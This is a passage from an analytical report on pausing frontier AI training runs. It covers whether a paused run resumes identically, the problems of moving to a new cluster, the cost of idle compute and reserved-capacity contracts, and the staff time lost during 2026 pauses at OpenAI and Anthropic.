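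Other pauses may not have been made public. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback and its April freeze only on August 31. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after the two weeks were over, and news of its October 1 restart appeared three weeks after the fact. In mid-August, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended its own higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A company that stopped a pretraining run for a month, found the problem and resumed would have no obvious reason to announce it.

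The public evidence on interruptions to pretraining runs comes from gaps much shorter than six weeks, such as Meta's planned maintenance stops and the 53-hour outage in Lablup's logs. If a government ordered a company to pause a half-finished pretraining run for six weeks, nobody outside the companies could point to an earlier run that had resumed successfully after a similar pause.

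## Whether a paused run resumes as the same run

There is no public example of a long pause in pretraining, so the best evidence on whether a paused run would resume as the same run is indirect. Researchers have trained the same model many times, moved partly trained models between sets of machines, and deliberately damaged models to see whether training recovers. The answer their findings support depends on how strictly "the same" is defined.

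### Three grades of reversibility

A resumed run is **bit-identical** if every weight matches, to the last binary digit, the weight that the uninterrupted run would have had.

A resumed run is **statistically equivalent** to an uninterrupted one if they differ no more than two runs of the same recipe would by chance. Developers can measure this chance variation by training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and data order. If the final loss has standard deviation σ across seeds, two runs end within about 2.8σ of each other 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests that the pause changed something.

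A resumed run is **merely able to continue** if training goes on and the loss keeps falling, but the finished model differs by more than chance would explain. Models can survive a lot of damage in this sense. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) simulated failures that wiped out whole blocks of layers in a model with 1.5 billion weights, with no checkpoint to reload. Each block had a 16% chance of failing in any hour. Lost blocks were replaced with a weighted average of their neighbours, and training continued. After 30,000 steps the damaged model's loss was about 0.09 higher than that of an undamaged one, or 0.06 higher with an improved version of the method. A developer's report that a run "resumed" therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the finished model is equivalent to one from an uninterrupted run.

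### Why the last bits change

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes. In some operations, each lane adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can vary between two runs on the same chip. The order can also vary when chips communicate. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks. Several chips may then write results into one buffer on a receiving chip, in the order the messages arrive. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the order of accumulation is the dominant source of such differences in training.

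Resuming on a different model of chip is another source of numerical differences. Some chips compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 the first way and 0.01 the second.

Changing the number of machines affects the training data as well as the rounding. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that each worker usually has its own random-number generator and its own queue of text, so a different number of workers produces batches in a different order. Unless the developer has planned for this, the resumed run trains on different text at each step than the original run would have.

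### What exact repetition costs

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed all of these sources of variation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every sum, so anyone can replay any step to the last bit on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. Engineering problems broke the run into seven segments over 29.5 days. After each restart, the run repeated some steps from the previous segment, and the team compared hashes, short fingerprints of the training state, to confirm the restart was exact. This is good evidence that a run can resume bit for bit, but on 48 GPUs the software was about five times slower than well-optimised ordinary software.

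Most of that overhead probably comes from making different kinds of chips produce the same results. A run that returns to the same machines needs only determinism, meaning that a computation gives the same result each time on the same hardware and software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built deterministic software for its frontier training, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead. Lanes used to add into a shared total, but now each section of the GPU adds into its own buffer, and a final pass sums the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek wanted determinism partly to trace the numerical causes of loss spikes. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a larger slowdown in software that runs finished models, where fixing the order reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%.

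PyTorch, a widely used training framework, can repeat a run exactly on one platform and release but generally does not guarantee exact results across GPU generations or PyTorch versions, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tested finished models and found that results matched exactly when the GPU model, software versions, number format and number of chips sharing the model stayed the same. A paused run can therefore resume bit-identically with acceptable overhead only if it gets back the same kind of chips, in the same arrangement, with the same software.

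### Evidence for statistical equivalence

Most developers care about the quality of the model and can accept numbers that differ in the last digits. They need to know how much a small disturbance can change the result.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the spread in final loss for a model with 300 million weights trained on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each setting. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source alone produced nearly the full spread, which agrees with earlier findings that a small instability can cause most of the variation between runs. Rounding differences after a pause might therefore also produce much of that spread, but there is no obvious reason for them to produce more. At σ = 0.0082, the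 final losses of 95% of pairs of runs should be within 0.023 of each other. The losses of Blagoev and colleagues' damaged models differed by well over that amount, though their model and data were different.

A pause late in a run should matter less than an early one, because the model keeps what it has already learned. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished the last tenth three times, each time on entirely different text. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tasks. Scores on single tasks varied more, with one commonsense test ranging from 63.1 to 64.8. A run that resumes on its original data should vary less. But the experiment is weak evidence about pauses early in training, when the learning rate is higher and the model is changing faster.

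Larger sets of runs are mostly reassuring too. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs across five model sizes and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, with some outliers. Its largest model had 410 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models give to each next token, a stricter test than comparing average scores. Models from different seeds first grew more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. If that trend continues, a frontier model should be less sensitive to a disturbance than the models in these experiments.

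All of this evidence is from pretraining. In RL the model's own output becomes its training data, so one changed token can change the rest of an attempt. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a model's answers change with the number of GPUs, the batch size and the GPU generation, even when the model always picks its most probable token. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that such changes moved one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Averaging over thousands of attempts may cancel much of this variation in training, but there is much less evidence that a paused run resumes as a statistically equivalent run in RL than in pretraining.

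### Why elapsed time does no harm by itself

Nothing in the training procedure depends on the calendar. Learning-rate schedules usually count steps, and Donaghy and colleagues' schedule counted tokens. After a short warm-up, it followed

η(n) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πn/N))

where n is the number of tokens used so far and N is the planned total of 400 billion. The rate fell from 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that. A run stopped at 200 billion tokens would resume at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ whether the gap lasted a minute or a year.

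Measuring a schedule in tokens rather than steps avoids a problem that can arise when the batch size changes. A developer who resumes with half the machines and halves the batch will reach the end of a step-based schedule after using only half of the remaining data.

### Moving to a different cluster

A deliberate pause frees machines that other teams will want, so after a long pause the run may resume on a different cluster. The developer then has to redistribute the saved state, find a layout that fits the new cluster and accept some loss of speed.

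Each chip normally saves only its own slice of the training state, so the files match one particular way of dividing the model. In 2024 the popular training frameworks could not easily resume from such files in a different layout, and the job would crash or start in an inconsistent state. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) solved this with a common format that stores three complete files for each block of weights, one for the weights and two for Adam's statistics. These files can then be cut into whatever slices the new layout needs. Without a common format, ten layouts would need 90 converters, one from each layout to every other. The conversion runs only when the layout changes, so ordinary saves take no longer. Loading, conversion included, took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as usual, which would add a minute or two to a five-minute load.

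Lian and colleagues trained a 350-million-weight model for 100 steps on eight GPUs, then continued it to step 200 in ten other layouts. They reported loss differences within 0.02 and attributed them to rounding, but their figures show the resumed runs ending between 0.03 below and 0.05 above the original. On the first resumed step, the losses fell into two tight groups, near 7.865 where one chip held each matrix and near 7.886 where two chips shared it. Rounding is unlikely to produce such a regular gap, and different random numbers in each layout seem a likelier cause. The model had barely begun to learn, so the test is weak evidence about a mature run. A better example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model that the team resumed at step 94,767 in a new layout, after which the loss continued on its earlier course.

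Memory limits the choice of layout. Llama 3.1 405B was trained as 128 complete copies on about 16,000 H100s, or about 125 GPUs per copy. Those 125 GPUs have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 10 terabytes in total, and the 4.9-terabyte training state fills about half of that. On the same number of older 40-gigabyte chips, the state would fill 97%, leaving almost no room for gradients and intermediate results. The developer would have to spread each copy over more chips, which would increase the time spent on communication between chips. After a long pause, the run is more likely to resume on newer chips. These usually have more memory, but a layout tuned for the old chips may use them inefficiently.

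Lao and colleagues warn that even a small change can slow training, exhaust memory or leave GPUs idle, because developers tune layouts closely to a particular cluster. Meta, for example, adjusted by hand which parts of Llama 3 went on which GPUs. The main phase of Donaghy and colleagues' run divided each batch into 288 pieces, six for each of 48 GPUs. With 40 GPUs, eight would have to process eight pieces each while the other 32 processed seven and then sat idle, so the run would be no faster than with 36.

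Operators also often reassign servers so that a job's machines are close together on the network, and a run that resumes on whatever machines are free may lose this placement. Lao and colleagues cite measurements in which network trouble slowed affected jobs by 15–35% on average.

Their own solution is to keep the layout and replace only the machines, with each new machine taking the same role as the one it replaces. The state then doesn't need to be converted, and the layout doesn't need to be retuned. This works for a few machines at a time, but a reserve of 6%, such as Alibaba's, cannot replace a whole cluster. To use the old layout after a long pause, a developer has to get back the same number of chips of the same type.

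### What changes outside the checkpoint

**Software and firmware.** Clusters need constant updates, and Lao and colleagues note that operators can't postpone urgent security patches for the length of a run. At the rate of Llama 3's planned stops, a run would have about 37 in six weeks. A running job absorbs changes a few at a time, and engineers can watch the loss after each. After a six-week pause, the changes all arrive together, and if the loss looks wrong, engineers don't know which one caused it. They can store a copy of the old software with the checkpoint, but restoring it doesn't make sense if the purpose of the pause was to replace that software. During its summer pause, OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing access privileges, so going back to the old setup would have defeated the purpose.

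**Data.** The training text doesn't change during a pause, but its order can. In Donaghy and colleagues' software, the order depends partly on each source's name, so renaming a dataset during the pause would reshuffle the data. A pause also makes the model less current at release. If its newest text is from June and a three-month pause moves its release from December to March, its knowledge is nine months old instead of six. The developer can add recent text to the rest of the run, which makes the model more current but the run less like the original.

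RL environments and graders are the parts of a run most likely to change, because the 2026 pauses happened partly to change them. OpenAI has been improving its reward models, which score attempts, to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable. If the average score was 0.60 and a stricter grader rejects one in ten attempts that used to pass, the average drops to 0.54 although the model is the same. Engineers who saw only the score might think the restart had damaged the model. Adam's saved statistics also come from gradients under the old graders, so it would be prudent to raise the learning rate gradually, as Marin did after changing its network.

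Engineers learn things about a run that no checkpoint records, such as which alarms are harmless and why somebody tightened a limit in the third week. After a three-month pause, some of them will have moved to other projects or companies. A detailed log, like the one Meta kept for OPT-175B, preserves some of this knowledge.

During the pause, another team may have rewired, repaired or replaced some of the hardware. A machine that now silently corrupts data would affect the resumed run just as it would a new run.

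A developer can catch many of these problems with little extra compute by keeping the last two checkpoints, resuming from the older one and comparing the repeated steps with the original log. With deterministic software on unchanged machines, the hashes should match exactly. Otherwise, the loss at each repeated step should be very close to its original value.

### A one-day stop on the same cluster

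Suppose a developer pauses a pretraining run for 24 hours, then resumes it without changing the machines or software. The operators save before stopping, so they lose no training steps. Restarting takes about ten minutes. If they saved every 100 steps of 20 seconds each, as Meta did, replaying the last interval takes another 33 minutes. The run therefore starts new training steps about 43 minutes after the pause ends.

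With deterministic software, the resumed run could be bit-identical to an uninterrupted one. Without it, the two should be statistically equivalent, and a day-long pause should not change that. The remaining risk is that the restart fails for some mundane reason, as restarts often did on Lablup's cluster. The developer can reduce this risk by not making unrelated upgrades during the pause.

### A three-month stop with a new recipe

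Suppose the developer planned an eight-month pretraining run and paused it for three months. Other teams have taken over the cluster, and the developer has been offered a newer cluster of similar speed. Better training methods have appeared in the meantime.

Resuming is probably possible. The developer would convert the checkpoint, find a layout, update the old code and replay some steps to check the result. The benefit depends on how much of the run was complete. At the same threefold annual gain as before, a fresh run of equal quality would now take 6.1 months. Resuming therefore saves almost nothing if the run stopped after two months and has six left, but it is clearly better if the run stopped after six months and has only two left.

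The break-even point moves if the old model runs slowly on the new cluster, which is plausible because developers choose a model's shape partly to suit their chips. The table gives, for two rates of improvement in methods, the share of the run that must already be complete for resuming to use less compute than starting again:

| Annual gain from better methods | Resumed run at full speed | Resumed run 10% slower |
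|---|---|---|
| 3× | 24% | 32% |
| 9× (twice as fast in logarithmic terms) | 42% | 48% |

The developer could also resume and adopt improvements midway, as Marin did, although a new model size or vocabulary usually won't fit the old weights. Under the definitions above, such a run counts only as able to continue, but it may well produce a better model than the original plan would have.

Developers sometimes abandon a checkpoint for other reasons, as OpenAI reportedly did with a research model after its September incident. An order to pause a healthy run for three months would probably end the run if it arrived in the first quarter of training, but would probably only delay it if it arrived in the last quarter.

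## What idle compute costs

A developer that pauses a training run keeps paying for most of the machines. The fourth premise is that this costs little because the developer can use the idle accelerators for other useful work. Whether it holds depends on which payments stop when training stops, and on how much of the remaining cost the other work can recover.

### Costs that continue and costs that stop

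A developer that owns its accelerators has already paid for them. The cost appears in its accounts as depreciation, the value that hardware loses as it ages. Suppose that an accelerator, with its share of the servers and network around it, cost $40,000 and will be useful for five years:

$40,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $0.91 an hour

The developer bears this cost whether or not the chip is busy. Leaving a chip idle for six weeks doesn't extend its useful life by six weeks, because developers retire chips mainly when newer ones do the same work for less money.

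Rent on leased chips is also due whether they are busy or idle. Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for the chips in a new group of data centers dedicated to its use, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Once all those chips are in place, the rent would average about $69 million a day.

Developers also rent from cloud providers. A customer who rents on demand can stop paying at any time, but nobody can count on finding 100,000 linked accelerators that way, so large developers reserve capacity far ahead. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. A decision it makes this month therefore cannot lower this month's bill.

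Electricity is the main cost that does stop. With their servers, network and cooling, 100,000 accelerators of the H100's generation draw about 140 megawatts. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a day's power costs

140 × 24 × $60 ≈ $202,000

The developer gets the full saving only if it switches everything off. If the idle machines stayed on and drew a fifth of their normal power, it would save about $161,000 a day. A customer who pays a cloud provider a flat hourly price saves nothing, because the provider keeps the difference.

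Long contracts can fix part of the energy bill too. Some of Anthropic's dedicated power and data-center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise annually. These arrangements include take-or-pay payments, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses what it ordered. Anthropic also pays for fuel, with no cap on the cost. An idle site should burn less fuel, but the take-or-pay payments stay the same.

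### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The best public evidence on reservation terms comes from Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". The amounts below for those three agreements come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the SpaceXAI terms come from Zinner.

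| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Serious breach by Google that it fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon that it fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft, or capacity it never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

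If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, which the contracts call a true-up. Suppose a developer has a minimum of $11 billion a year, about Anthropic's average annual commitment to Amazon, and had planned to spend $11.5 billion. If a pause cuts its use by $1 billion, to $10.5 billion, it owes a true-up of $0.5 billion and saves only $0.5 billion. A developer that had planned to spend exactly the minimum would save nothing.

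The cost of a pause depends heavily on how often the supplier checks spending against the minimum. If it checks only the ten-year total, a developer can make up six weeks of missed use later, and the pause just postpones some spending. An annual or quarterly check leaves far less time to catch up.

A pause gives Anthropic no right to cancel any of the three minimums. A government order to pause probably wouldn't help much either, because contracts commonly excuse a party from work the law has made impossible but still require it to pay what it owes.

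The SpaceXAI agreements are more flexible, but cancelling them takes 90 days' notice, which is too slow for a short pause. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month, so the notice period would cost about $9 billion. None of the year's pauses lasted 90 days, so cancelling only makes sense for a developer that expects a much longer stop and accepts that it may not get the capacity back.

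A stop of a year or more would let Anthropic avoid more of the costs. Its strategy for its dedicated sites is to commit to the buildings first and the chips later, so it could order fewer chips for the unfinished buildings. It could also drop any Microsoft capacity that was late.

News reports give different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments because they cover different sets of contracts, and later filings include deals signed after June. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and Forlini gives $542–567 billion for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest figure, $900.9 billion, from a November 10 amendment. These totals overstate what a pause would waste, because most of the money pays for capacity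 that suppliers will deliver years from now, and one training run uses only part of what Anthropic has today. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, about $194 million a day, is a better guide to the scale of the fixed bill.

### The formula and an example

The cost of the idle time is

loss = (1 − r) × N × 24 × p × d

where N is the number of accelerators, p is the hourly cost of each one, d is the length of the pause in days and r is the share of value that the developer recovers through redeployment. If the chips sit idle, r is 0. If the other work is worth as much as the chips cost, r is 1 and the loss is zero.

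As an illustration, take 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour. A day costs

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million

Two fully idle weeks therefore cost $67 million, and six weeks cost $202 million. If redeployment recovers 80% of the value, the six weeks cost about $40 million. Power is only about 4% of the daily cost, so switching the whole cluster off for six weeks would save just $8.5 million.

Meta's Llama 3 run lost up to 10% of its 54 days to faults, or up to 5.4 idle days. With r at 0.8, a two-week pause wastes as much machine time as 2.8 idle days, about half of that upper figure. A six-week pause wastes 8.4 idle days, about one and a half times as much as the faults. If the machines had no other work, the six-week pause would waste 42 idle days, nearly eight times as much.

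The cost of the pause can also be compared with the cost of the run. Both include N × 24 × p for each day, so the cluster size and the price cancel:

loss ÷ compute cost of the run = (1 − r) × d / D

where D is the length of the run in days. For the run of 10²⁷ operations described at the start, which would take 200,000 H100s about 117 days, six idle weeks add 36% to the cost of the compute, and 7% if r is 0.8. An outsider who knows neither the price nor the size of the cluster can still make this estimate.

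### Prices in late 2026

Two dollars an hour is a round number and somewhat low for late 2026. On October 16, an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate that week, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The two measures use different data, so the gap isn't simply a discount. Completed rentals are the better guide to what capacity costs, though neither figure is what a frontier developer pays for a whole cluster under a multi-year contract.

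The table shows the formula's results for the illustration above and for a cluster of 200,000 H100s at $2.74 per GPU-hour, which costs about $13.2 million a day. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| Cluster and length of pause | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at $2, two weeks | 67 | 34 | 13 | 3 |
| 100,000 at $2, six weeks | 202 | 101 | 40 | 10 |
| 200,000 at $2.74, two weeks | 184 | 92 | 37 | 9 |
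| 200,000 at $2.74, six weeks | 552 | 276 | 110 | 28 |

Newer chips cost much more per hour. In November, SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. These prices are presumably per chip-hour, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers were competing in April to pay $14 an hour for Blackwell chips at Amazon. A Blackwell chip performs roughly two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100, so about 80,000 of them would match the larger cluster in the table. At $11 an hour each, leaving them idle for six weeks would cost $887 million.

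That is probably close to the top of the range for a cluster of this speed. The Amazon price was for spot capacity, spare machines that a provider rents out at a changing price and can take back at short notice. A developer that signed a long contract before prices rose is likely to pay far less. The sources of these figures also have commercial interests. SemiAnalysis published its account of a shortage while launching an index of H100 rental prices, and a provider's asking price may be well above what its largest customers pay.

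Anthropic's accounts are a useful check because they record its actual spending. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or about $107 million a day. The 200,000-H100 cluster would cost about 12% of that. Pausing one very large run would therefore free a modest part of the computers at a company of Anthropic's size, and the rest would keep working.

### Reasons to expect a high r

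No frontier developer appears to have published a figure for r, so the evidence is indirect. Much of it suggests that r is high, because the leading developers are short of compute.

Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it has consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute". A company selling shares has reason to stress demand, but US law makes it liable for false statements in this document, and its revenue grew by about 47% in one quarter. The shortage also follows from how Anthropic buys compute. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. If demand grows faster than that, Anthropic will usually have fewer chips than it could use, so there will be other work for any chip that is freed.

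Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, to protect capacity for existing ones. At $2.74 an hour, $200 rents an H100 for 73 hours, so a new subscriber who used less than that each month would have covered the rental price of the chips. OpenAI had also paused some training runs by then. Any machine from those runs that could serve customers could have earned revenue, but the pauses did not free enough suitable machines to end the shortage. The paused runs may have been small, or OpenAI may already have given their machines to researchers.

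Research can also use a lot of the idle capacity. Fortune reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued while OpenAI's largest RL runs were on hold. The experiments that lead up to a frontier model can use more compute than the final run, so a large developer usually has a queue of them. They suit a pause because each needs only a small part of the cluster, and engineers can checkpoint and stop them at short notice when the main run resumes.

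A pause can free up capacity for customers even if the freed chips are poor at running finished models. The developer can move experiments onto those chips and serve customers from the machines the experiments were using. This takes software that can place work on many kinds of hardware. Anthropic has built such a system, which assigns jobs across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says it took "years of significant investment."

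A developer with no use for its machines may be able to rent them out. Brokers say some AI startups are quietly doing this, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The developer could even make a profit. If it reserved H100s at $2 and rented them out at $2.74, r would be 1.37 before fees. GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while AI token prices fell (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*), so renting out chips became more attractive relative to selling tokens from them.

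Serving customers can still earn much more than the chips cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and took in $16.3 billion of revenue, nearly $7 for each dollar spent on that compute. At that rate, r would be far above 1. But Anthropic could have moved its training chips to paying customers at any time and did not. Either it had too few additional customers whom those chips could serve, or its executives thought the next model was worth more. In the second case, the formula understates the loss because it values the training at the price of the chips. The omitted loss is mostly revenue lost by releasing the model later, which belongs to the cost of delay.

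### Reasons to expect a low r

It helps to break r into three factors:

r = m × t × v

Here m is the share of the machines that can take other work, t is the share of the pause that they spend doing it, and v is the value of an hour of that work divided by the cost of the hour. Because r is the product of the three, it is only 0.73 when each of them is 0.9. For r to reach 0.8, they have to average about 0.93.

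A pretraining cluster includes an expensive fast network because all its chips have to pool their gradients at every step. Small experiments hardly use that network, but the developer still pays for it, which lowers v. The chips may also be poorly suited to serving models. SemiAnalysis notes that large mixture-of-experts models run best on Nvidia's latest systems, which join many chips closely together, while H100s can still be the best value for training. A developer that paused a run on H100s would therefore free chips that are worth less for serving its largest models than for training.

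The safety rules of a deliberate pause may prohibit the work that would otherwise fill the machines. Together, OpenAI's July and September stops ruled out letting frontier models execute code, evaluating them and using them internally, which are among the first things researchers would do with spare accelerators. An order to suspend all advanced AI development would also rule out most experiments, leaving little except serving models that are already on sale.

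Some of the work that the rules allow exists only because of the pause, such as testing sandboxes or searching old logs for signs of trouble. It may be worth doing, but it doesn't recover the value of the training. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in at Hugging Face probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in compute, about what the 100,000-accelerator cluster costs in one to three days.

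**Short pauses.** Moving other work onto a large cluster takes time, and so does clearing it off again. Suppose the two together waste three days:

| Length of pause | Days of other work | t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 0% |
| 1 week | 4 | 57% |
| 2 weeks | 11 | 79% |
| 6 weeks | 39 | 93% |

For a two-week pause, this alone keeps r below 0.8 unless the other work is worth more than the chips cost. For stops of an hour or two, r is practically zero. If false alarms under OpenAI's alert procedure stopped a run for two hours a day, the 100,000-accelerator cluster would waste $400,000 a day. Over six weeks that would total $17 million, about the cost of a single two-week pause with an r of 0.75.

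If a pause has no end date and could end at any time, a manager has to choose work that can stop at short notice, and an outside tenant will want a firm date or a discount. The planned length of a pause therefore matters for t as much as the actual length does. Anthropic set a six-week minimum for its pretraining delay, which makes the freed capacity much easier to use than OpenAI's in September, when OpenAI gave no end date. Renting to outsiders also fits badly with a pause meant to improve security, since it would put outside programs on machines the developer is trying to secure.

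These considerations suggest an r of perhaps 0.7 to 0.9 when a large developer pauses one run for a known period of several weeks and continues its other research. For a sudden two-week stop, 0.5 is a safer guess, and r could be even lower for a halt to all frontier research. These figures are judgments, because nobody outside the companies has seen how busy the machines were. A startup that has reserved one cluster for one model would do worse than a large developer in every case, because it has no customers or queued experiments to move onto the machines and would depend on finding a tenant.

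### When many machines come free at once

Redeployment gets harder as the pause grows, because the developer uses up its best alternatives first. Anthropic's accounts give a sense of how soon that might happen. Global Data Center Hub puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. The $2.4 billion for serving customers was 27% of that, which leaves about 73% for research, training and everything else. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute alone, which is more than the total. That figure probably includes other research spending, such as salaries.)

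If those shares still held in the third quarter, the 200,000-H100 run would take 12% of Anthropic's compute and serving customers would take 27%. Giving all the freed machines to customers would increase the compute serving them by almost half. Anthropic's revenue grew by about that much in the quarter, but so much extra demand is unlikely to exist on the day of a pause, so experiments would have to use a good part of the freed capacity.

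If Anthropic had to stop everything except serving customers, the idle 73% of its compute would cost about $78 million a day, or $3.3 billion over six weeks, before any redeployment. To use that compute, the service would have to grow to 3.7 times its size. Price cuts would attract some of that demand, but each extra token would bring in less money.

A pause across the whole industry would also weaken the rental market. A single developer can rent its chips to a rival that is still training, but if all developers stop together, they will all be looking for tenants at once. Rents were already falling in late November without a pause. The cut Parekh describes was 29%, and it came as Anthropic was returning chips to SpaceX. Lower rents would hurt any developer that had counted on subletting to cover its fixed payments.

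Idle compute would therefore cost more per accelerator in a pause that binds the whole industry than in one that a single company chooses. However, a company would lose less ground to its rivals in an industry-wide pause, because they would stop too. A government that orders such a pause could lower the idle cost by allowing smaller experiments and safety research to continue, since these can use the same machines.

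## Staff time and schedule slippage

The fourth premise holds that a pause is cheap partly because the people working on the run have plenty of other work, which is mostly true. In the illustration below, a six-week pause wastes about $9 million of staff time, compared with $202 million for leaving 100,000 accelerators idle for the same period. Schedule slippage, the delay that a pause causes in the model's completion or release, is harder to price and may well cost more than either.

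### What wasted staff time costs

A developer keeps paying its staff during a pause, just as it keeps paying for reserved compute. The cost of the pause is the share of their work that it wastes:

loss = s × H × w × d / 365

A pause wastes H × w × (d/365) × s in staff costs, where H is the number of people, w is the yearly cost of employing each, d is the length of the pause in days and s is the share of their work that they lose. For example, 300 people at $1 million a year each cost $34.5 million over six weeks. If they lose a quarter of their work, the pause wastes $8.6 million.

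A quarter of six weeks is 7.5 working days. A team could lose that much by switching tasks twice. It might take three days to hand over and learn the new task, then four and a half to come back, reread the logs and check the restarted run. These losses barely depend on the length of the pause. A two-week pause with the same two handovers would also waste about $8.6 million, three quarters of the $11.5 million that the developer pays the team in that time. Several short pauses therefore waste more staff time than one long pause, unless they are too short for anyone to switch tasks.

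Some staff would also lose more time than others. The engineers who watch the run and answer its alarms have the least to do while it is stopped, but most of the work of preparing data, building RL environments and writing tests can continue. If 50 of the 300 people operate the run and lose 60% of their time, the other 250 have to lose 18% each for the average loss to reach 25%. An 18% loss for that group seems plausible for a sudden stop but high for a planned one.

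The $1 million per person is a round number covering salary, shares and overheads, not a reported average. At $3 million a person, the same pause would waste $26 million of staff time. The loss may also exceed the researchers' pay, because a company short of good researchers would usually rather have their work than the money.

Epoch AI's 2024 cost study allows a rough check. It found that research staff account for 29–49% of a model's development cost, which implies 41–96 cents of staff costs for every dollar of compute. At that ratio, a six-week run with $202 million of compute would have $83–194 million of staff costs, and losing a quarter of the work would waste $21–49 million of that. These figures are probably too high for 2026, because research teams are unlikely to have grown as fast as spending on compute since the study.

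### Transfers to security and alignment work

The companies that paused in 2026 gave their staff other work. Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused frontier training in August. Anthropic says it reassigned roughly 150 product engineers in April. If they stayed away from their usual work for two months, their time cost about $25 million, assuming $1 million a year each.

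In its latest transfer, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It had already moved dozens of people from the same teams indefinitely. Engineers are also replacing outside components of Anthropic's software with in-house code to make the model weights harder to steal, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

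Whether these transfers are a cost of pausing or its purpose is debatable. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post lists them among several "costly actions" that Anthropic has taken besides the delay. They are a cost to the next model's development, since skilled people have stopped working on it. But Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On that view, the transfers are the purpose of the delay.

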